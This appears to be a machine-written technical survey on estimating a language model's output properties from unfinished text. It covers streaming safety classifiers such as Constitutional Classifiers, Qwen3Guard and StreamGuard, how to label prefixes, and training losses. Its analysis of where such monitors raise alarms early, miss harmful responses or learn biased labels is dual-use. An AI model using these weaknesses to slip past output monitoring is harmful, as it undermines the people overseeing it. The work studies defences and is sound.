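# Predicting properties of a language model's finished output from a partial one

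## What is predicted, and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before an answer is finished, the people running the model may want to know whether it will give instructions for a weapon, whether a solution will reach the right number, or whether a translation will be formal. Methods that estimate such properties from the unfinished text are called value functions, process verifiers, future discriminators and streaming safeguards. The names come from different areas of machine learning, but most of these methods estimate the same quantity, or one similar enough to be confused with it.

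### From tokens to the prefix value

At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for an end marker. A sampling routine picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks a token, the token is added to the text and the model runs again on the longer text. If it picks the end marker, the text is finished. The probability of a finished text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens and the end marker as each was picked, so the next-token probabilities determine a probability for every possible finished text.

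The *prefix* is the prompt plus the output written so far. A *completion* is a finished text that begins with that prefix, including the prefix itself. The *base model* is the language model that generates the output, and the *attribute* is the property of the completion to be predicted, usually a yes-or-no property.

A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a completion has the attribute. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wanted a model to finish rhyming couplets, and their judge was a program that checked metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The program accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own second lines. A "correct couplet" here means one it accepts, so a predictor trained on its verdicts will learn the same narrow standard.

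The quantity to predict is the *prefix value*:

V(x₁…xᵢ) = P(attribute | x₁…xᵢ)

Here x₁…xᵢ are the tokens so far, and the base model samples the future tokens from its own probabilities. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the predicted quantity more generally, as the expected value of any numerical function of the finished text, given that the text begins with this prefix. If the function is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the rest, the expected value is the probability above. One of the paper's examples is the probability that a model emits something harmful.

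The prefix value depends on the prefix, the base model and the judge, so the same half-written answer has a different value under a more careful model. It is an average over the completions the model might write. A half-finished proof that could be completed correctly can therefore have a low prefix value, because the model will seldom complete it correctly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a special symbol for its value function to distinguish it from the one common in reinforcement learning, which takes the best possible completion instead of the average.

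### A case small enough to compute

Rohatgi and colleagues use an example in which the prefix value has an exact formula. The "model" writes a string of H letters, each of them a, b or c with equal chance, and the attribute is "contains no c". Suppose h letters exist and none of them is a c. Each of the H − h letters still to come avoids c with probability 2/3, so the value is (2/3)^(H−h). At the first c the value drops to 0 and stays there. For H = 5:

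| Letters so far, none a c | Chance that the finished string has no c | Chance that it has a c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32/243 ≈ 0.132 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 16/81 ≈ 0.198 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 8/27 ≈ 0.296 | 0.704 |
| 3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The prefix "ab" has value 8/27. If the next letter is a or b, the value rises to 4/9, and if it is c, the value falls to 0. The average of the three is (4/9 + 4/9 + 0)/3 = 8/27, the same as the original value. The same calculation works on every row. This property, called *temporal consistency*, means that a prefix's current value equals its expected value after the next token. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, write it as an identity that holds at every step before the last. Re and colleagues give the version for texts of varying length, where stopping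 is one of the possible next moves and its value is the judge's verdict on the text so far.

The identity holds for true probabilities, but a trained predictor may well violate it. The value can still change from token to token. In the table, it rises at every letter of a string that happens to avoid c. The identity rules out changes that are predictable on average, because the present value would already include any predictable rise. It also limits the probability of a token that takes the value to 0. If a prefix has value 0.6, such a token can have a probability of at most 0.4, because the other tokens have to supply the whole 0.6 and none of them can lead to a value above 1.

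Real text has no such formula, since nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible continuation. The direct substitute is the *rollout*, a completion sampled from the prefix and checked by the judge. The share of rollouts with the attribute is an unbiased estimate of the prefix value V, with variance V(1 − V)/M for M independent rollouts. For a prefix with value 8/27, the typical error is about 0.14 with ten rollouts and 0.014 with a thousand. An answer of 500 tokens has 500 prefixes, so estimating the value of each one this way takes a lot of computation. This motivates the *prefix predictor*, a trained model that estimates the value from the prefix, or gives a score to use instead.

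In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran rollouts on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token of an answer, they substituted each reasonably probable alternative and sampled a batch of continuations from it. A second language model extracted the final answers. They weighted each sample by its own probability instead of taking a plain average. This favours likelier continuations, so their curves only approximate prefix values. On one question about a film actor, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, where the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara, a wrong answer. The paper has many such cases, some of them at punctuation marks. Prefix values in real text can evidently jump as abruptly as they do in the toy string, even where a reader would notice no change.

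### Three questions that look alike

A prediction from a partial output may concern whether the prefix already has an attribute, whether this particular completion will have it, or how likely a completion is to have it. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people predicting one of these and evaluating their predictions against another.

The prefix "ab" does not have the attribute "contains a c", but the finished string may or may not have it, since "ababa" and "abacb" are both possible. The probability that it will can be calculated exactly and is 0.704. Someone who knows this probability and has to answer yes or no will say yes, and will be wrong about three times in ten. Maystre and colleagues split the uncertainty behind a prediction into uncertainty about how the rest of the text will unfold and uncertainty about what label the finished text will get. A rule-based judge removes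 the second part, but the first remains for any predictor that sees only the prefix, unless the prefix already determines the label.

With harmful text, whether the output so far is harmful and whether the finished output will be harmful can have very different answers. For *Kelp* (2025), a paper on a detector that monitors output as it is generated, a language model located the first harmful word in each sample. That word was among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of samples, so almost every answer that will turn harmful is still harmless during those positions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on blocking dangerous output, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how this affects training. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful. A classifier trained in the standard way to predict the label of the whole exchange will settle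 on 0.5 throughout the opening. They consider this a fault because they want a detector that responds only once harm is present, and they changed the training to get one. But 0.5 is the correct estimate of the prefix value if the two continuations are equally common.

The same ambiguity makes test results hard to interpret. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses, and two competing detectors tended to raise alarms well before it. The paper calls these alarms premature and suggests that the detectors may be reacting to keywords. That may be right, but each of these responses did become unsafe, so the early alarms were also correct forecasts. Only the alarm rate on harmless responses with similar openings could show whether the detectors were predicting unsafe content or raising alarms too readily. Labels on finished responses don't resolve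 the ambiguity either because, as *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out, they don't show when the unsafe content first appears, and so whether a detector was right not to raise an alarm before then.

The way some scores are calculated makes them answers to the first of the three questions. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) gives each token a hazard q between 0 and 1 and combines these hazards into a running risk, R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ), which can never fall. In the toy case, suppose q is 1 for a c and 0 for any other letter. R is then 0 until the first c and 1 from there on, so it shows exactly whether the string already contains a c. The chance that the finished string will contain one starts at 0.868 and, as long as no c appears, falls to 0.333 with one letter to go, a decrease that a score that can never fall cannot reflect.

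### Tools for building and measuring a predictor

A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, typically by giving each class a probability. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the base model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes to predict the next token. Many classifiers first compute a *logit*, which for a yes-or-no question is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of yes. The logit is zero when p is 1/2 and negative when p is smaller. For example, it is about −0.86 when p is 8/27. A language model's logits are the raw scores, one per token, that it converts into next-token probabilities.

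*Cross-entropy* is the usual penalty in training. If a predictor gives "yes" probability p, the penalty is −log p when the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Predicting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, which is why training on yes-or-no outcomes can yield probabilities. For "ab" and "contains no c", the average penalty is 0.608 in natural logarithms for a predictor that always gives the true probability, 8/27, and 0.693 for one that always gives 0.5. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q, as the average under P of log(P/Q). It is zero only when the two are the same. If the 32 strings without a c are taken as equally likely, their KL divergence from the toy model's full set of 243 is log(243/32) ≈ 2.03.

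Once a threshold turns scores into alarms, other measures apply. *Recall* is the share of harmful answers that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and a detector flags 90 answers, 80 of them harmful, then recall is 80%, the false positive rate is 10 in 900, or 1.1%, and F1 is about 0.84. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would make about 93% of the alarms false. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on live traffic.

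### What the prediction is for, and where it came from

One use is to stop output. Cunningham and colleagues run a probe on every exchange while the model writes, pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and block the rest of the answer if the combined score is too high. Another use is to drop weak answers early. A system starts many solutions to a mathematics problem and devotes its computation to those that look promising, which Maystre and colleagues found possible after only a few tokens. The last use is to steer the output. At each step, a program multiplies the probability of every candidate token by the predicted value of the prefix that token would create, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples from them. The *implied conditional model* is the resulting distribution over whole texts. Stopping output requires a score that means the same thing from one conversation to the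 next, while dropping answers requires only a ranking. Steering depends on the ratios between the candidate tokens' predicted values at a single step, because rescaling removes any common factor.

The idea of predicting a finished text's properties from a partial one took shape in work on steering language models. An older steering technique, weighted decoding, adds a bonus or penalty to each candidate word's log-probability according to features of that word in its context. *Hafez*, a poetry generator by Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), used lists of curse words and topical words, and a feature for alliteration with the previous word. These features score only the text as it stands, which can produce poor results. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) rewarded question words to make a chatbot ask more questions, but the output could degenerate into "What???????", and penalizing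 the same words discouraged innocent remarks about learning how to knit. By then, others had trained models to predict properties of the finished text. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) fitted a function that predicts a property of the whole text, such as its length or translation score, from every prefix. They added this prediction to the word's log-probability with an adjustable weight. *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, by He, Lu and colleagues (2017), predicted the final score a partial translation would receive if the translation model finished it. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein predicted yes-or-no attributes such as formality. They trained a binary classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, with the finished text's label as the target, and used Bayes' rule to combine the classifier's probability with the base model's.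 *FUDGE* presents predicting the finished text, rather than scoring the current one, as its key difference from earlier weighted decoding. That is fair for the word-list methods but less so for the two look-ahead papers of 2017. Its more distinctive step was to treat the prediction as a probability, so that a perfect predictor would yield exactly the base model's distribution over texts that have the attribute.

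## Choosing the target and labelling partial texts

Training a predictor requires a label for each unfinished text, and there is more than one sensible way to choose it. *FUDGE* gave every prefix the label of the finished text. Some developers instead sample many possible endings for a prefix and average their labels, or mark the point at which a text first becomes harmful. The choice determines what quantity the predictor learns to estimate, and therefore what counts as a mistake.

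### Three labels for the same string

Take the toy model again, which writes five letters, each a, b or c with equal chance, and let a c stand for harmful content. Suppose it has written "abcab". The prefixes of that string get these labels:

| Letters so far | Final label | Rollout label, with very many rollouts | Boundary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.868 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0.802 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0.704 | 0 |
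| abc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| abca | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| abcab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *final label* is the judge's verdict on the completion, copied to every prefix. It requires the least judging of the three, since one verdict on a 500-token answer yields 500 labelled prefixes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses it to train a language model that scores another model's answers after every token. The training pushes each score towards the label of the whole text.

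For the *rollout label*, a program samples several completions from the prefix and averages the judge's scores. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained their detector StreamGuard on such averages in *Predict, Don't React*. Sampling sixteen rollouts at each position of a 500-token answer produces 8,000 completions for the judge to score, but the label directly estimates the prefix value for the model that wrote the completions.

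The *boundary label* is 0 until the text first has the attribute and 1 from that token on. A predictor trained on it learns to recognize harm that is already present. The c in the toy string is easy to locate, but people often disagree about where an answer turns harmful. To build a timing test for the detector in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team asked annotators to mark the first harmful sentence, because annotators seldom agree on a single token. The team still had to discard the samples on which annotators disagreed.

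The Qwen Team automatically labelled every token for training. For each response already known to be unsafe or controversial, a program cut the text off after each token and had several language models continue it. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier for finished texts, then judged the completions. A token passed this first check if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments. For the second check, a large language model read only the text so far, with instructions not to guess what would follow, and decided whether it was already unsafe. The first token to pass both checks became the boundary. That token and all later ones received the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens were labelled safe.

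The toy model shows why the second check is needed. Before the model has written any letters, the chance of a c is 0.868, which is above 85%, so rollouts alone would put the boundary before the start of the string. The Qwen Team likewise explains that language models may continue a harmless text harmfully whatever its last token was, so rollouts can overstate that token's risk. The rollouts correctly estimate the future risk for those models, but a boundary label is supposed to describe the text so far.

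Boundary labels can also come from another model. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the token labels for their detector from the already trained Qwen3Guard-Stream model, so any tendency of that model to raise alarms too early passed into their training data. To reduce such alarms, for instance on the word "overdose" in advice on preventing overdoses, they added a second model that predicts a summary of the coming text before deciding whether an alarm should stand.

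The training data for that second model have their own bias. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from truncated responses, and another model removed those that did not fit the real continuation. Suppose a prefix has two possible futures, with chances of 70% and 30%, and GPT-4o guesses each of them that often. The filter keeps only the guesses that match, so the likelier future makes up (0.7 × 0.7)/(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 84%, of the remaining examples, which makes the future look more predictable than it was.

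### When final labels and rollout labels lead to the same predictor

In the table, "ab" has a final label of 1 and a rollout label of 0.704. The final label depends on the finished string, so it is 0 when "ab" begins "ababa", which contains no c. Of the 27 equally likely strings that begin with "ab", 19 contain a c, so a large training set sampled from the toy model will label "ab" 1 about 19 times in 27. The predictor has to give the same number for "ab" every time, and 19/27, or 0.704, gives the lowest average cross-entropy. This equals the rollout label. Maystre and colleagues likewise describe this direct estimate as the share of sequences passing through a state that end in a given class.

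Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove the general result for squared error. If the predictor scores the prefix v and the finished text's verdict is r, the error is (v − r)² = v² − 2vr + r². The last term does not depend on the predictor, so it has no effect on training. In the middle term, averaging over the possible continuations replaces r with its expected value given the prefix, which is the prefix value. On average, then, each training step changes the predictor as it would if the labels were the true prefix values. The proof requires the training texts to come from the base model.

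A final label is in effect a rollout label with one rollout, the rest of the training text. Both kinds of label have the same expected value, but they differ in noise. For "ab", the typical error is 0.46 for a single verdict and 0.11 for the average of sixteen. That comparison makes rollouts look better than they are, because generating sixteen of them takes nearly as much computation as generating sixteen new texts, each of which would supply a label for all of its own prefixes. However, the final labels within one text all depend on the same verdict, so if an answer that was very unlikely to become harmful does so anyway, all 500 of its prefixes get a 1.

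Maystre and colleagues point out that the noise is worst early in a text, where most of the outcome is still undecided. The noise would average out if many training texts shared the same opening. But the prefix includes the prompt, so a dataset with one answer per prompt may contain a particular prompt followed by "The" only once. The predictor then has to average over prefixes that are similar but not identical.

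How much the noise matters seems to depend on the attribute. Mudgal and colleagues compared a predictor trained on final labels with one whose targets came from its own predictions one token later. The first was much noisier at predicting response length. When picking the response that people had preferred for helpfulness and harmlessness, the first was right 62.9% of the time and the second 63.1%. Neither predictor used rollout labels, so this is only indirect evidence about how much sixteen rollouts would help.

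### Texts from another source, and rebalanced data

Developers of safety detectors rarely meet the condition in the proof. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests produce few harmful texts, so developers get examples from other models. The Qwen Team generated unsafe responses with pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to be useful but not to refuse. It wrote both harmful and harmless outputs for each query, and another model filtered out any refusals.

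In ordinary use, a refusal is probably the most common reply to a dangerous request, so a dataset without refusals is little help in estimating how often the guarded model would comply. In the toy case, suppose the training strings come from a writer who picks c half the time. The final labels on "ab" then average 0.875, which is the correct prefix value for this writer, but the toy model's value is 0.704.

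This mismatch is easy to defend in Sharma and colleagues' case. They are concerned with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusal training, and a successfully jailbroken guarded model may well behave like a helpful-only one. They also set the alarm threshold afterwards, using separate data that included ordinary conversations. A detector used this way has to score harmful texts higher than harmless ones, but its scores need not be probabilities.

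Rebalancing has a similar effect even when every text comes from the right model. Of the 243 possible toy strings, 211 contain a c, so giving both kinds equal total weight means weighting each string without a c about 6.6 times as heavily. Among the strings that begin with "ab", the 8 harmless ones then count as 52.75 against 19 harmful ones, and the average label drops from 0.704 to 0.265. The odds of harm change by the same factor at every prefix, so the change can be reversed if the factor is known.

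The Qwen Team observed this effect in its classifier for finished texts. Training on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones made the classifier accept some borderline texts that it had called unsafe when trained on equal numbers. The team then used the effect to label texts "controversial". It trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and applied the label wherever their predictions conflicted.

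Neither problem affects rollout labels, provided that the base model writes the rollouts. If a developer fills the training set with harmful strings or takes the prefixes from a different writer, the rollout label on "ab" will still average 0.704, because the toy model writes a new ending each time. This is arguably a better reason to spend compute on rollouts than the reduction in noise.

It also helps in judging an objection that Kavumba and colleagues make to final labels. They argue that if every prefix gets the verdict on the finished answer, even a neutral first word like "The" is wrongly labelled unsafe whenever the answer turns out to be unsafe. That is true of the individual label, but the predictor won't necessarily treat "The" as unsafe, because the word also begins many harmless answers, where its label is 0. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful and "The" begins the same share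 of harmful and harmless answers, a predictor trained on a large sample of those answers will give "The" a score of 0.01, which is correct.

If the developer first balances the data so that half the answers are harmful, the score becomes 0.5 and the objection holds. It also partly holds when each prompt has only one answer. If the only answer to a dangerous prompt is harmful, every prefix of that answer is labelled 1, and no example with that prompt is labelled 0. Rollouts would supply the missing examples, including refusals that might have followed the same opening. The objection is therefore a good one against many of the datasets developers use, but it is weak against final labels in general. Kavumba and colleagues could have tested this by training StreamGuard on the verdicts they already had for every finished text in their training data, but they report no such comparison.

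### Harmless openings that can lead either way

Even with perfect data, people disagree about what score a harmless opening should get. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no usable instructions, so a detector trained on boundary labels may classify it as safe. They want a high score because the likely continuations are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues want the score to stay low until harmful content appears.

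The labels still describe the whole exchange, and the low score comes from giving more weight during training to positions where the probe's score was high. A low score early in a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe scores later positions high, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Training on the final label therefore leads to the prefix value only if every position has the same weight.

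Anthropic's earlier detector was closer to the view of Kavumba and colleagues, since Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict the harmfulness of the full text from each prefix. But they too departed from the prefix value, by gradually replacing the score at each token during training with the highest score so far. They did this because a system cannot undo its decision to stop an answer. A high score on an opening that turns out to be harmless then also counts as an error at every later position, which discourages early alarms.

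When the score is used for blocking, there is a strong case for giving a harmless opening a low score, even if the answer may become harmful later. Imagine 100 answers with the same harmless opening, 50 of which will become harmful. Blocking them all at the opening stops the 50 harmful answers but also ruins the other 50. A detector that waits for the first harmful words stops only the harmful answers, though a few harmful words get out. Cunningham and colleagues can accept this because they are guarding against detailed, usable instructions, and they count an attack as successful only if the answer is detailed enough. It would not be acceptable for a private phone number, which does its damage as soon as it appears. Waiting also requires a detector that reliably recognizes the harm when it appears, whereas forecasting gives the system more than one chance to detect it.

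The future risk is more useful when false alarms matter little. For example, mistakenly sending an answer to a more careful checker or abandoning one of twenty drafts only wastes some computation. The future risk matters most for steering. After "To build a bomb, first you must", almost every fluent continuation is harmful. A score that stays low until the instructions begin can't steer the program away from that phrase, and by the time the score rises, there may be no good token left to choose.

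A threshold can make much of this difference irrelevant in practice. A system that blocks text only when the score is above 0.9 will ignore a shared opening that scores 0.5, whichever target its developers intended. The choice of target matters most for openings that usually lead to harm but contain none yet.

### How StreamGuard was labelled and tested

*Predict, Don't React* is the most detailed attempt so far to build a safety detector on rollout labels. Kavumba and colleagues took prompts and responses from the training portions of four public safety datasets. For unsafe prompts, they sampled sixteen continuations of each partial response, four from each of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B. The judge that scored the continuations was Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, a classifier for finished texts that counts controversial content as unsafe. The label was the average score, except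 at the last token, where it was the dataset's own label. When the judge and the dataset disagree, this switch makes the target jump at the last token regardless of the text.

Rollout labels always depend on which models write the rollouts, and here there were several. If a prefix leads to harm in 80% of one model's continuations and 10% of another's, the average of 45% is wrong for both. By the definition of the prefix value, the rollouts should come from the base model, sampled as it will be in use. Kavumba and colleagues wanted a detector that would work with any model, so they had no single base model to use. They also warn against generators that make every early prefix look dangerous or refuse so often that they hide the risk. This advice is sensible, but following it means choosing the generators partly for the labels they produce.

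They tested timing on the 813 unsafe responses in which the Qwen Team's annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. Two unsafe predictions in a row counted as an alarm. An alarm was *on time* if it came by the end of the marked sentence and *late* if it came afterwards. A response with no alarm was *missed*. They used the end of the sentence as the cutoff because its first words are usually neutral and nobody had marked the exact harmful token. They measured false alarms on XSTest, which includes harmless responses that share vocabulary with unsafe requests. The baseline was Qwen3Guard-Stream, the detector trained on boundary labels, in versions that also count controversial content as unsafe.

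| Detector | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B, built on Llama 3 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 0.6B, built on Qwen3 | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B-strict | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream at both sizes, with almost the same rate of false alarms. At 8 billion parameters, the difference in misses was three percentage points, or about 24 responses. By this measure, StreamGuard's alarms did not come detectably earlier. Of the responses that each 8B detector flagged at all, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. StreamGuard's higher overall on-time rate comes entirely from catching responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed.

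The test leaves little room for early warning because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. A detector seldom has to predict more than a sentence ahead to be on time. Every response in the set is also unsafe, so a detector that raised an alarm at the second token of every text would always be on time. The on-time rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate, which comes from a different collection of texts.

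The gain is also hard to credit to the rollout labels alone. Only StreamGuard was trained on forecasts, but the two 8B detectors also differ in their underlying model and training texts. StreamGuard's average F1 was 1.5 points higher both on responses (81.9 against 80.4) and on complete prompts (88.2 against 86.7). A complete prompt leaves nothing to forecast, so something other than forecasting must have contributed.

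The smaller pair of detectors in the table is a fairer comparison because both build on Qwen3 models of the same size. In this pair, StreamGuard scored lower than the baseline on prompts (F1 of 82.3 against 84.7) but missed half as many harmful responses. This suggests that the rollout labels helped, although the training texts could also explain the result.

StreamGuard's judge, Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, belongs to the same family as the baseline, Qwen3Guard-Stream. The Qwen Team used the same kind of classifier to judge the rollouts behind the baseline's boundary labels, so both detectors learned similar definitions of harm. The team that set this standard also had the test responses annotated. The similarity makes the comparison fairer, since neither detector has the advantage of being trained on a definition closer to the test's. But StreamGuard's results may be less impressive under a different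 definition of harm.

### What changed when the labels changed

Kavumba and colleagues also varied how they made the labels while keeping the 8B Llama 3 model and the rest of the procedure fixed. These experiments are more informative about labels than the comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

| How the labels were made | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
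| Mean score, four generators | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Highest score, four generators | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Lowest score, four generators | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |
| Mean score, two generators | 90.3% | 3.1% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 81.1 |
| Mean score, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Mean score, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |

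The first three rows differ in the quantity the detector learns. Suppose each verdict is 0 or 1, and a prefix has a value of 0.1 under all four generators. The mean of sixteen verdicts is then about 0.1, but the highest is 1 if at least one rollout is harmful, which happens 81% of the time. If the value is 0.9, the lowest verdict is 1 only 19% of the time, since all sixteen rollouts must be harmful. Labels based on the highest verdict therefore indicate whether harm is possible, while labels based on the lowest indicate whether it is nearly certain.

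The lowest score is close to a boundary label, since harm becomes nearly certain at about the point where it appears. Replacing it with the mean raised the on-time rate by ten points and the false alarm rate by less than half a point. This is the paper's closest thing to a controlled test of forecasting against detection, and it supports forecasting. It isn't conclusive, because every version has the same default alarm threshold of 0.5. With a lower threshold, the detector trained on lowest scores might have caught in time many of the responses it flagged late or missed, though with more false alarms.

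The choice of generator mattered more than the choice of detector. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of responses with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, but for only 85.9% with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. That gap was nearly three times StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the Qwen2.5 version did worse than that baseline. A likely reason is that Qwen2.5 7B refuses or changes course more often in the middle of an answer, which lowers the labels on early prefixes, though the paper does not measure this. The version with two generators missed more harmful responses than the version with four, even though it had 32 rollouts per prefix, twice the usual number.

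Labelling fewer positions barely affected the detector's performance. In one version, Kavumba and colleagues labelled only about every eighth token after the first, and the detector was on time for 93.1% of responses, missed 4.6% and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the harmless ones. For a 500-token answer, this reduces the number of completions from 8,000 to about 1,000. Across all the schedules they tried, the on-time rate stayed between 92.4% and 93.5%. Neighbouring prefixes usually have similar values, so most of the skipped labels would have added little information. The result may not carry over to a task such as mathematics, where one wrong token can decide the outcome.

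Labels made in this way can also be used to train other models. Kavumba and colleagues made theirs with Llama 3's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and reused them for Gemma and Qwen models by matching each label to the text of its prefix. A Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, trained on these labels, missed only 3.5% of the harmful responses. Boundary labels refer to a numbered token in one tokenizer's division of the text, but a developer could convert them in the same way, because a boundary is also a place in the text. Kavumba and colleagues nevertheless present reuse as an advantage of their labels over boundary labels. The choice of generators is harder to transfer, because the labels still describe what Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 would have written next.

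## Training the predictor

A loss function penalizes the difference between the predictor's score and its target, and training adjusts the predictor to reduce the total penalty. Predictors trained on the same labelled texts with different losses can produce scores that mean different things, because the losses may weight the prefixes differently or replace some of the labels. In the formulas below, pₜ is the predictor's score for the prefix ending at token t, T is the number of tokens in the text, and y is the final label, which is 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if not.

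### Cross-entropy against the final label

The simplest loss compares the score at every prefix with the final label:

L = −Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

Maystre and colleagues call this direct cross-entropy and describe it as the usual way to train models that check another model's answers token by token. They divide the sum by T so that a long text counts no more than a short one. Sharma and colleagues add the standard next-token prediction loss, which keeps their classifier from becoming too different from the language model it started as.

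The toy model can illustrate one step of training, with "contains a c" as the attribute. Suppose the predictor gives "ab" a score of 0.5, which is a logit of 0, and the training text is "abcab". The label is 1 and the penalty is 0.693. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit is p − y, or −0.5, so a step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit to 0.5 and the score to 0.622. If the text had been "ababa", a step with the same learning rate would have lowered the score to 0.378. The steps cancel when the score equals the prefix value, 19/27, because 19 of the 27 possible strings raise the logit by 8/27 each and the other 8 lower it by 19/27 each.

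Squared error, like cross-entropy, is minimized in expectation when the score equals the true probability, but it corrects confident mistakes weakly. If the score p is the sigmoid of a logit and y is the label, the derivative of (p − y)² with respect to the logit is 2(p − y)p(1 − p). For a prefix with label 1 and a score of 0.01, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.02 under squared error. Maystre and colleagues therefore consider squared error a poor fit for yes-or-no outcomes, and criticize Mudgal and colleagues for using it.

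Training only on finished texts works badly for early prediction. On Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, Maystre and colleagues trained one classifier that way and another with direct cross-entropy, which also trains on prefixes. After 16 tokens, the first named the right topic 9.4% of the time and the second 40.1%. Training on prefixes may also help with finished texts, but the evidence is mixed. Direct cross-entropy did better on finished texts in two of their four datasets, tied in one and did slightly worse in the other.

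*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where a value model estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out so that training can reward the tokens that improve it. Developers often start the value model from a reward model, which has been trained to score only finished answers. Yuan and colleagues found that such a model gives earlier tokens lower scores, apparently because the text looks incomplete. In their experiments, this made early tokens look better than they were, and the language model learned to write much shorter answers. Training the value model beforehand on every prefix of answers from a fixed language model prevented the collapse.

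### Training each prediction towards the next one

The final label is a noisy target early in a text. Maystre and colleagues replace it, at every prefix except the last, with the predictor's own score one token later:

L = H(y, p_T) + Σ H(p′ₜ₊₁, pₜ), summed over t < T

H(q, p) is the cross-entropy −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and training treats the score p′ as a constant. Temporal consistency makes the later prediction a reasonable target for the earlier one. The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that Maystre and colleagues adapted to classification.

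Suppose the predictor gives "ab" 0.5 and "aba" 0.6. When the training text continues with "a", the target for "ab" is 0.6, whatever the final label is. The gradient on the logit then has size 0.1, compared with 0.5 if the final label were the target. If the predictor is already correct for three-letter prefixes, the possible targets for "ab" are 0.556, 0.556 and 1. They average 0.704, the correct value for "ab", with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the final label.

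The three-letter predictions have to be right first, but at the start of training they are close to random, and only the last prefix has a real verdict as its target. If each prefix had its own stored score, updated once per round, the verdict's influence would move back one token per round, so it would take 500 rounds to reach the first prediction of a 500-token answer.

Keeping the later score fixed also matters, because training could otherwise close the gap between the two scores by moving either one. For example, suppose a four-letter prefix has no c, and the chance of a c is 1/3. Minimizing the squared differences along the last two steps, with every score free to move, gives finished strings a score of 0.667 if they contain a c and 0.167 if they don't, instead of 1 and 0. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) and *The LLM Already Knows*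 (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both write the loss as a plain squared difference between successive predictions. Code that followed those formulas literally, with neither score fixed, would have this problem.

Maystre and colleagues also give a version that mixes real verdicts with later predictions. It sets the target at the last token to y and works backwards:

zₜ = λzₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ)p′ₜ₊₁

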